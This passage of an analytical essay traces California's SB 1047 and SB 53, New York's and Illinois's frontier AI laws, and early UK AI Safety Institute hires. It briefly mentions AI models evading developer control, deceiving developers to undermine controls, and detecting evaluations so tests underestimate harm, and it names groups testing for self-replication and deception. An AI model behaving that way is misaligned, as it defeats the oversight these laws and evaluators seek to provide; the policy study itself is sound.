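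Two clauses went further. A developer could not begin training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, and it could not release a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person would do so. These clauses count against the narrower charge of solutionism, because they covered cases in which no safeguard was good enough. However, the developer made the initial judgement about what was unreasonable, and it didn't need state approval to train or release a model.

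### Enforcement and the public side

The bill would have let the attorney general sue violators. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A court could also have awarded damages to people harmed by the violation, and held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

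A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model, but it could have issued this or any other preventive order only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. State officials who merely disagreed with a company's reading of worrying test results would have struggled to stop a release.

Officials would have learned about violations partly from employees. Developers could not prevent their staff from taking evidence to the attorney general or punish them for it, and the attorney general could publish the complaints. Companies that rented out large computing clusters were another source. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, method of payment and business purpose. It had to keep records for seven years, hand them to the state on request and be able to shut down in an emergency. These rules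 applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that speed would reach the threshold for a covered model in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer.

The new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have been part of California's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed developers' certificates and published a summary, along with anonymised incident reports. It would also have issued standards, accredited outside bodies to certify that developers followed them, and advised the attorney general on possible violations. One advisory committee would have told the governor when an AI danger might justify a state of emergency, and another would have represented open-source AI.

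The division would also have had to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. The bill's original text required it to consider, when drafting them, how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. A developer that did less than its rivals might therefore have found it harder to defend itself in court.

The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters and developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices. The state would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research into safe deployment and "equitable innovation", though the original text made this depend on funding in a later budget. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that giving startups, researchers and community groups a part in development would help align AI "with the values and needs of California communities".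 This view treats public participation as a way to make AI serve people better, which fits the broader-means reading more closely than the ends reading.

### Sorting the provisions

The table below sorts the provisions of the March version into technical requirements, organisational duties and public powers. It has one row for each distinct duty or power, and omits definitions, fees and the rules on mistaken determinations. The last column gives another class that a reader could reasonably choose.

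| Provision | Class | Also arguable as |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before training on whether the model could be hazardous | Technical | |
| Protection against theft and misuse | Technical | |
| Ability to shut the model down | Technical | |
| Compliance with covered guidance | Technical | Public power |
| Capability tests after training | Technical | |
| Safeguards before release | Technical | |
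| Means of tracing harm to model and user | Technical | |
| Emergency shutdown at clusters | Technical | |
| Safety and security protocol | Organisational | Technical |
| Responsible senior staff and audits | Organisational | |
| Annual review of the protocol | Organisational | |
| Bar on training at unreasonable risk | Organisational | Public power |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Organisational | Public power |
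| Requirements for developers who build on the model | Organisational | |
| Periodic re-evaluation of safeguards | Organisational | Technical |
| Protocol and certificates for the state | Organisational | Public power |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Organisational | Public power |
| Whistleblower protection | Organisational | Public power |
| Customer checks and records at clusters | Organisational | Public power |
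| Uniform, public prices | Organisational | |
| Lawsuits for damages, injunctions and deletion | Public power | |
| Penalties of 10 and 30 percent | Public power | |
| Joint liability of affiliated companies | Public power | |
| Publication of whistleblower complaints | Public power | |
| State review of certificates | Public power | |
| Advice to the attorney general on violations | Public power | |
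| State guidance and standards | Public power | Technical |
| Accreditation of outside certifiers | Public power | |
| Publication of incident reports | Public power | |
| Model jury instructions | Public power | |
| Advice to the governor on emergencies | Public power | |
| The division's other advice, monitoring and forums | Public power | None of the three |
| CalCompute | Public power | None of the three |

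The totals depend on the doubtful cases:

| Method of counting | Technical | Organisational | Public power |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Safety protocol moved to technical | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| All cases arguable as technical moved there | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| All cases arguable as public power moved there | 7 | 6 | 20 |

The safety protocol is the hardest to place because it contains something from each class. Its tests concern the model, its procedure for making changes concerns the company, and the Frontier Model Division could add its own criteria. CalCompute is also hard to place, because it would have given the state its own computers but no power over any company.

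Technical requirements make up at most a third of the rows under any of these methods. This is weaker evidence against the vehicle reading than it appears, because many of the other provisions supported the testing. Developers would have had to list their tests in the protocol and report the results in certificates for the division to review. A supporter who cared only about tests and safeguards would have wanted nearly all of these supporting provisions.

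Such a supporter would have had less use for the lawsuits by injured people, the emergency advice or the bar on training. Those provisions fit the broader-means reading better. CalCompute and the pricing rules also fit that reading better, but the sponsors' different aims matter for those two.

### The sponsors and the drafting

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and a sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. SB 1047's three sponsors each explained their support to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

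The Center for AI Safety cited its 2023 statement on extinction and a warning from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that developers now needed to check new models carefully for catastrophic capabilities. Encode Justice, the youth organisation, praised four safeguards: testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous capabilities, and monitoring with the option of a shutdown. Economic Security California Action wanted the pricing rules on competition grounds. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models and could favour some customers over others.

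The sponsors still emphasized different things in August, when *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, collected their reactions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, praised "safety testing requirements and guardrails". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, the economic-justice group, wanted to "ensure the public can decide how critical technology benefits society". Her statement comes closest to the ends reading. The safety sponsors' public statements fit the vehicle reading better than the bill does, though a press release rarely contains anyone's full reasons.

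The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill without sponsoring it, wrote to Wiener asking him either to let the Frontier Model Division audit developers or to require independent audits. It said big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It also asked for limits on private donations to CalCompute, which might give the companies influence over the state that regulated them. Because limiting donations, unlike auditing, does not help enforce technical tests, this request is some of the best evidence from the bill's early months that safety advocates cared about the independence of public bodies.

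It is less clear who wrote the first text. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, relayed a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea from "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. The blog also credited the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. Pirate Wires, a news outlet hostile to the bill, focused on Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Gorrell (2024) wrote in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* that the centre's lobbying arm "helped draft" the bill. A later Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, claimed that the centre and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name".

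No known first-hand account supports the stronger claim. The Senate committee's analysis names the sponsors but not the drafters. Pirate Wires' *California's Controversial AI Bill* reported Calvin saying on a podcast that the Action Fund was created partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting the centre. The Action Fund probably helped shape the text at Wiener's invitation. Hendrycks led its parent organisation and publicly backed the bill, but it is not known how much of the wording was his.

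Hendrycks may also have had a business motive. Gorrell reported in June 2024 that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose compliance tools seemed suited to the audits the bill would require. But the March version only required developers to use outside auditors "as appropriate", so the bill did not guarantee such a company any customers.

### The case against the bill and the replies

Many critics feared for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. They had good reason, because the March text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the possession of "a person". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the amended text of 16 April, kept that wording. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. The bill also required developers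 to stop others from turning a model into a dangerous one, which the developer of an open model would have struggled to do. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

Wiener replied that the duties applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million, and that the vast majority of startups would have none. He was right about direct duties, but part of the complaint was about indirect effects. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and investor, argued in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the threat of lawsuits would discourage large companies from sharing their models with small ones.

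The shutdown problem was easier to fix. By June the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. The wider conflict over open models remained, because the feature that makes them useful to startups also makes it impossible to recall a dangerous one.

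Industry groups also objected that the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and thought the federal government should deal with the issue. A coalition it led asked how developers could follow "industry best practices" when the industry was still working out what they were, and wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute. Wiener answered that he had deliberately left the guidance open because the field would keep changing. He also thought the White House and Congress were unlikely to act. The California Senate Judiciary Committee partly sided with the coalition, calling the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener promised to keep working on it.

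Before training a model, developers would only have had to decide whether they could make the safety determination. If they couldn't, they could have taken the required precautions and trained the model anyway. The committee also rejected the coalition's argument that the bill put developers in an impossible position by making them prove a model safe before training it, when they could not test it until they had trained it.

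The complaint about missing standards is also relevant to solutionism, because a law that requires tests before anyone knows how to run them properly may rest on the assumption that a technical answer will turn up. SB 1047 relied heavily on future guidance. But if the tests had never become good enough, a developer could not have made the safety determination and would have remained under the bill's other duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The outcome would then have depended on a court's judgment of what was unreasonable rather than on a technical standard.

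The most basic objection was that the harms were speculative. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, accused Wiener of making developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Ng argued more mildly that the bill regulated hypothetical risks when it should regulate concrete applications. In response, Calvin told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in a machine that wakes up and kills everyone. He said AI could also cause more ordinary catastrophes, such as by helping hackers and foreign states disable critical infrastructure, or by designing and deploying biological weapons. The Senate committee noted that the heads of leading AI companies had themselves signed the statement on extinction risk.

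Those signatures show that the concern was not confined to activists, but they don't show how likely the harms were. Wiener himself accepted that models in early 2024 lacked hazardous capabilities. His case for acting early was that developers could not know what the next generation could do without testing it. Requiring tests is a sensible response to that uncertainty. Large costs or a ban would be harder to justify on such evidence, and the bill did not ban models for their size alone.

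Supporters also pointed out that companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased model weights. The sponsors continued because they wanted a law that made such promises binding, rather than just agreement in principle. This fits both the broader-means reading and a version of the vehicle reading in which advocates didn't trust companies to keep testing once it became expensive.

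### Reading motives from a text

SB 1047 allowed for the possibility that a model should not be trained at all, that a company would owe damages, and that a regulator would have its own standards. These provisions are evidence that the bill's backers considered remedies beyond better engineering.

The bill's text doesn't show who wanted each clause or how much. The pricing rules may have mattered a great deal to Economic Security California Action and very little to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, though both sponsored the bill. The whistleblower clauses built on existing sections of California's Labor Code, so drafters may have added them out of conviction, or because they were easy to adapt and hard to oppose.

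LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024. The last omits the Frontier Model Division, so a reader who started there might not realize that the sponsors had wanted a new regulator.

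## What was kept and what was given up after SB 1047

Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and several other public powers from SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Until then, the bill had been getting stricter. The March version left outside audits largely to the developer's judgement. By the summer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill required third-party audits, and the committee proposed placing the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models.

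From August on, advocates had to choose which clauses to defend. Those choices are better evidence than the first draft of what they valued, although companies and two governors also shaped the results.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's founders came out of the safety community, but SB 1047 would have regulated their company, so its letters about the bill are poor evidence about advocates with no business at stake. The letters are still the most detailed record of what a developer wanted. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood, and promised to support it if Wiener made all of its proposed changes.

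Anthropic's letter defined a "safety core" worth preserving: frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about how it works, and have an incentive to make it effective. Most of the powers the bill gave the state fell outside this core. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to stop the state from suing a company over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, unless a catastrophe was imminent. Its other requests included dropping the pricing rules and the customer checks at computing clusters, narrowing the whistleblower clauses, and giving companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

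Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own plan and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might write the wrong practices into its rules and hold the whole industry to them.

Anthropic proposed to rely on liability after the fact. Developers could write whatever safety plan they liked, but if a defect in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic's letter gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts don't hold the laptop's manufacturer responsible, because it could not realistically have prevented the attack, but Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train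 its model to refuse to help.

Although liability is a legal remedy, its main purpose in this proposal was to make companies find better safeguards without an official having to specify them, which fits the vehicle reading. Liability is least reliable against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

### The amendments of August 2024

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, is the closest thing to a sponsor's own account of the changes. Calvin wrote that the amendments removed the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would take over what he called the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models stayed and grew from five members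 to nine.

Calvin's list ranks the Division's duties. Its three items include regulating auditors, a power the amendments strengthened, but not advising the governor on AI emergencies, which was one of the Division's jobs in the March version. The Division could only have advised auditors. Under the amendments, the agency's rules would bind them, and the attorney general could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. These stronger rules were in the bill itself, though a sponsor writing after a defeat will naturally present what survived as the important part.

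Under the amended bill, developers would have sent the attorney general a statement of compliance instead of a certificate under penalty of perjury. This was a smaller loss than it sounds, because existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied.

The limit on lawsuits had larger consequences. Under the amended bill, the state could have sought civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so it could not have fined a company for recklessness that had not yet caused either. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* called this the most significant amendment and noted that Anthropic had requested it. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, when a violation threatened irreparable injury.

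The legal standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which developers would have had to take to prevent critical harm. Reasonable care is the usual standard in American negligence law, and a court applying it would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol. This came close to what Anthropic had proposed.

The loss of the regulator came with more public disclosure. Under the earlier text, developers would have sent their protocols and audit reports to the Division. Under the later text, they would have had to publish redacted versions and give the attorney general the full versions on request. Economic Security California Action lost the pricing rules it had wanted but remained a sponsor. CalCompute, the public computing cluster, stayed in the bill and moved to the University of California.

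In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's proposal. The company thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it wasn't certain. It still objected to the binding rules for auditors, the injunctions, the customer checks, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

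House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who also opposed the bill, acknowledged the improvements but wrote that "substantial problems" remained. Supporters accepted less than they had called for. On 7 August, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) had called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it did not include a licensing regime. Eight days later, amendments removed the bill's proposed regulator. The sponsors' joint press release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), still listed Bengio and Hinton among the bill's supporters.

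### The veto

Both houses had passed the bill by 29 August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to its scope. He argued that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally dangerous. The bill also took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

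The second objection resembles Dobbe's argument about settings, and has the same weakness when the danger is help with biological weapons.

Newsom did not object to the Board, the audits or the attorney general's powers. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". If his stated reasons were the real ones, the sponsors had given up their regulator without fixing the problem that led to the veto. But a veto message is a public justification, and companies had lobbied hard against the bill, so he may have had other reasons. Wiener complained that the governor's office could have raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

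The bill's supporters emphasized different things in their reactions to the veto. Wiener called it a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". Calvin called it a gamble with public safety. Economic Security California Action's release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), stressed the accountability of large technology companies and the loss of CalCompute. Aguirre (2024), who directs the Future of Life Institute, repeated that the bill only held companies to their existing promises, and accused the companies of believing they should be "accountable to no one".

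### "Trust but verify"

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, to advise California on what to do next. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, policymakers would draw on the knowledge of developers, who know the most about their own models, while making sure that outsiders can check what the developers claim.

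Bommasani and colleagues base their case partly on the history of other industries. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessments could have given policymakers the evidence they needed. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as oil companies, but they cite an index on which major AI developers averaged only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release.

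Their recommendations include public disclosure, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and protection for whistleblowers. They also want a system that collects reports of harm after a model's release, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious accident. They argue that disclosures should often go to the public as well as officials, since journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm.

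Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal, goal", because it makes accountability possible but often can't provide it without independent checks. This comes close to stating the broader-means reading outright. But it is weak evidence about the safety community, because the writers were mostly academics working at the request of a governor who had just vetoed the community's bill. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed the draft, but so did many legal scholars and computer scientists with other concerns.

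Bommasani and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on tests alone. Recent research suggested that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test might underestimate the harm a model would do once released. A whistleblower or an accident report could reveal what the test missed. So even an advocate who cared only about whether models were safe would need non-technical evidence.

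### How SB 53 works

Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill's sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a safety advocacy group. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, did not sponsor SB 53. Supporters included Anthropic, unions, children's advocates and safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

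The law applies to "frontier developers", who train or start training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had annual revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. It covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of these things:

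- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the measures it takes in response, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights and its internal governance. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds and measures, but the developer must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

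Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, usually every three months. Internal use matters because a model can escape control or help a malicious employee before its release.

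A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which must give legislators and the governor an anonymised summary each year. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

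The whistleblower clauses protect employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

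Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Senator Scott Wiener's office says in *What They Are Saying* that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

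CalCompute also remains. A 14-member consortium plans it, with three members from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, but the work depends on funding from the legislature.

### The cuts of September 2025

The committee had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by ten votes to none. The bill was meant to carry out "trust but verify", and the main way to verify in that version was a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The requirement was gone from the text of 5 September 2025. In its analysis, the committee attributes this and the other late cuts to "opposition concerns", and adds that the audit clause had matched the emphasis on independent evaluation in the work of Bommasani and colleagues.

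Other late amendments also reduced what outsiders could learn or do:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, including outside testers and auditors.
- Risk assessments of internally used models no longer had to be public. Summaries would go to the state in confidence.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.
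- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, now counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The last change makes the reporting system less useful as a warning, because the theft of a dangerous model is worth knowing about before anyone dies.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Despite the cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. They also noted that Bommasani and colleagues had advised against using developers' size to decide which ones to regulate, as the bill's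 revenue threshold did, because small companies can build powerful models.

SB 53 came to resemble the bill Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. It created no new regulator and did not require companies to check their customers. Companies wrote their own plans and had 15 days to report incidents. The state could penalize them before any harm occurred, but mainly for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or not following their plans. The main omission was new liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In August 2024 Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval, and SB 53 still did not fine companies for having weak plans.

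Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and argued that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version sent to Governor Kathy Hochul gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

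Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act closely into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, but Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, a tenth of the original figure.

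The final RAISE Act also has an oversight office, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The California committee's September 2025 comparison of the two bills mentions no such office in RAISE, so it was probably added in the negotiations with Hochul. If so, New York's legislators ended up with weaker penalties and the kind of public body to oversee developers that the California sponsors had lost two years earlier.

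Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely modelled on California's and the amended New York one, but SB 315 restores the audits that California had dropped. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that developers will need third-party audits from 2028, two years earlier than the abandoned Californian clause would have required. No other American jurisdiction has such a requirement. OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed this one. It argued that a few large states could set a national standard in practice. That prospect may have made a strict clause easier to accept than different rules in every state.

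The table below uses the same three classes as before. The last column lists selected provisions of the two later laws.

| Provision | Class | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047 at the veto | SB 53 as signed | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Technical | Required | Required before release | Left to the company's framework | |
| Ability to shut a model down | Technical | Required | Required | Not required | |
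| Safeguards against catastrophe | Technical | Required | Reasonable care | Left to the company's framework | |
| Safety protocol or framework | Organisational | Sent to the state | Published | Published | Both states |
| Third-party audits | Organisational | "As appropriate" | Required | None | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Organisational | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New York, 72 hours |
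| Whistleblower protection | Organisational | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Only employees who work on critical risks | |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Organisational | Required | Required | None | |
| Uniform prices | Organisational | Required | None | None | |
| Bar on release at unreasonable risk | Organisational | Yes | Yes | None | |
| Dedicated public body | Public power | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None | New York, oversight office |
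| Maximum penalty | Public power | 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | New York, $1 million for a first violation |
| Liability for harm | Public power | Damages for victims | Depends partly on the quality of the protocol | Nothing new | |
| CalCompute | Public power | Planned | Planned | Planned | |

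### What the sponsors refused to trade

SB 53 directly orders none of the technical measures that SB 1047 would have required. Advocates who saw legislation only as a vehicle for spreading such measures would be expected to give them up last, but they might still have considered SB 53 a good compromise. The largest developers already had safety plans and tested their models, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what they claim to do. A law that makes companies publish such plans and follow them could preserve the tests without requiring any particular one.

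The concessions do little to support the ends reading. SB 53 gives the public its clearest role by reserving seats for unions and public-interest groups in the CalCompute consortium. That clause survived every round of cuts, but the consortium only plans a computing cluster and has no authority over frontier developers. The clause would probably have survived without anyone fighting for it, because CalCompute costs the industry nothing and offers startups and universities cheaper computing power.

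Support for the final version of SB 53 is weak evidence of what its supporters wanted from a law. After one veto, the realistic alternative was probably another year without a law, so someone who wanted a powerful regulator and someone who only wanted more testing would both have preferred SB 53 to nothing. The Assembly committee also warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the September cuts, so its list of supporters doesn't prove that they all accepted the loss of the audits.

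The sponsors may still have thought audits important when California's bill lost them. Illinois enacted audits ten months later with OpenAI's endorsement, which suggests that the obstacle in California was political. The Illinois clause is evidence of what safety advocates wanted only if they asked for it.

The provisions that Wiener and the sponsors refused to give up in August 2024 are more informative, because refusing risked losing Anthropic's support. The company had promised it only if it got every change it asked for. In THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders" but did not include everything stakeholders had requested. He removed the Division and limited the penalties, but he kept the injunctions, the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and much of the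 whistleblower protection, and he made the rules for auditors binding.

These clauses help people outside a company find out what it is doing or stop it, and none of them changes a model. That fits the broader-means reading, but it also fits a vehicle reading in which advocates expected companies to cut corners on their tests. Some of the clauses may have survived because of other coalition members, such as unions, which had their own reasons to protect whistleblowers. The audits are easier to connect to the safety community. The Future of Life Institute had asked for them in the bill's early months, and Calvin counted the power to regulate auditors among the three most important to save.

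## Who was hired by the UK and US institutes

The sponsors of SB 1047 gave up the regulator they had proposed, but the UK and US governments created new public bodies on their own initiative and recruited several prominent safety researchers. These hires are good evidence of which skills each institute could use, because an institute can only do work its staff know how to do. They are weaker evidence of what the safety community wanted from institutions, because ministers and officials chose whom to hire, and what people think institutions are for is hard to infer from their last employer.

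### The first hires in London

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023. The ministry that housed it then had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave these figures in its first progress report that September. The report also included a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that no one in government could get AI right.

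After 11 weeks, the taskforce had recruited researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations in or close to the safety community: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It did not publish how many came from each. The best-known hires of the first eight months had varied backgrounds.

| Person | Background | Role | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
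| Yarin Gal | Machine learning, Oxford | Research director | September 2023 |
| David Krueger | Deep learning and alignment, Cambridge | Planning research before the Bletchley summit | September 2023 |
| Ollie Ilott | Downing Street, Covid strategy, Brexit negotiations | Director | September 2023 |
| Jade Leung | AI governance, OpenAI | Chief technology officer from May 2024 | October 2023 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Social harms of AI, Humane Intelligence | Research director | October 2023 |
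| Geoffrey Irving | Alignment, Google DeepMind | Research director | February 2024 |
| Chris Summerfield | Cognitive neuroscience, Oxford | Research director, societal impacts | February 2024 |

Irving was the most prominent hire. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise machines more capable than people, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. In *AI Safety Institute*, the body's third progress report, Hogarth (2024) recalled a potential recruit who had doubted the previous July that the government would ever hire someone like him.

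The taskforce also named seven advisers in September 2023. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Three worked in national security: the director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who represented the prime minister in preparations for the summit. None of these first advisers represented regulators, trade unions or consumers, though the taskforce promised to name more.

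National security officials had more seats than the safety community. Their presence suggests that the government was as concerned about hostile states and terrorists as about AI escaping human control. It also makes it harder to claim that safety advocates captured the body, because the head of GCHQ did not get her view of AI from the safety community's online forums.

The safety community was better represented among the outside partners. By late October the taskforce had 11 partners, and at least four belonged to the community: ARC Evals (since renamed METR), Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and Apollo Research. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and Apollo studies deception by AI models. The other partners included RAND, a large American think tank, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity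 firm.

These ties overlapped, since Christiano advised the taskforce and had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, from which ARC Evals grew. The taskforce said that its appointments followed the ministry's normal policy on conflicts of interest. The field was so small that the taskforce would have struggled to find experienced testers whom its advisers didn't already know.

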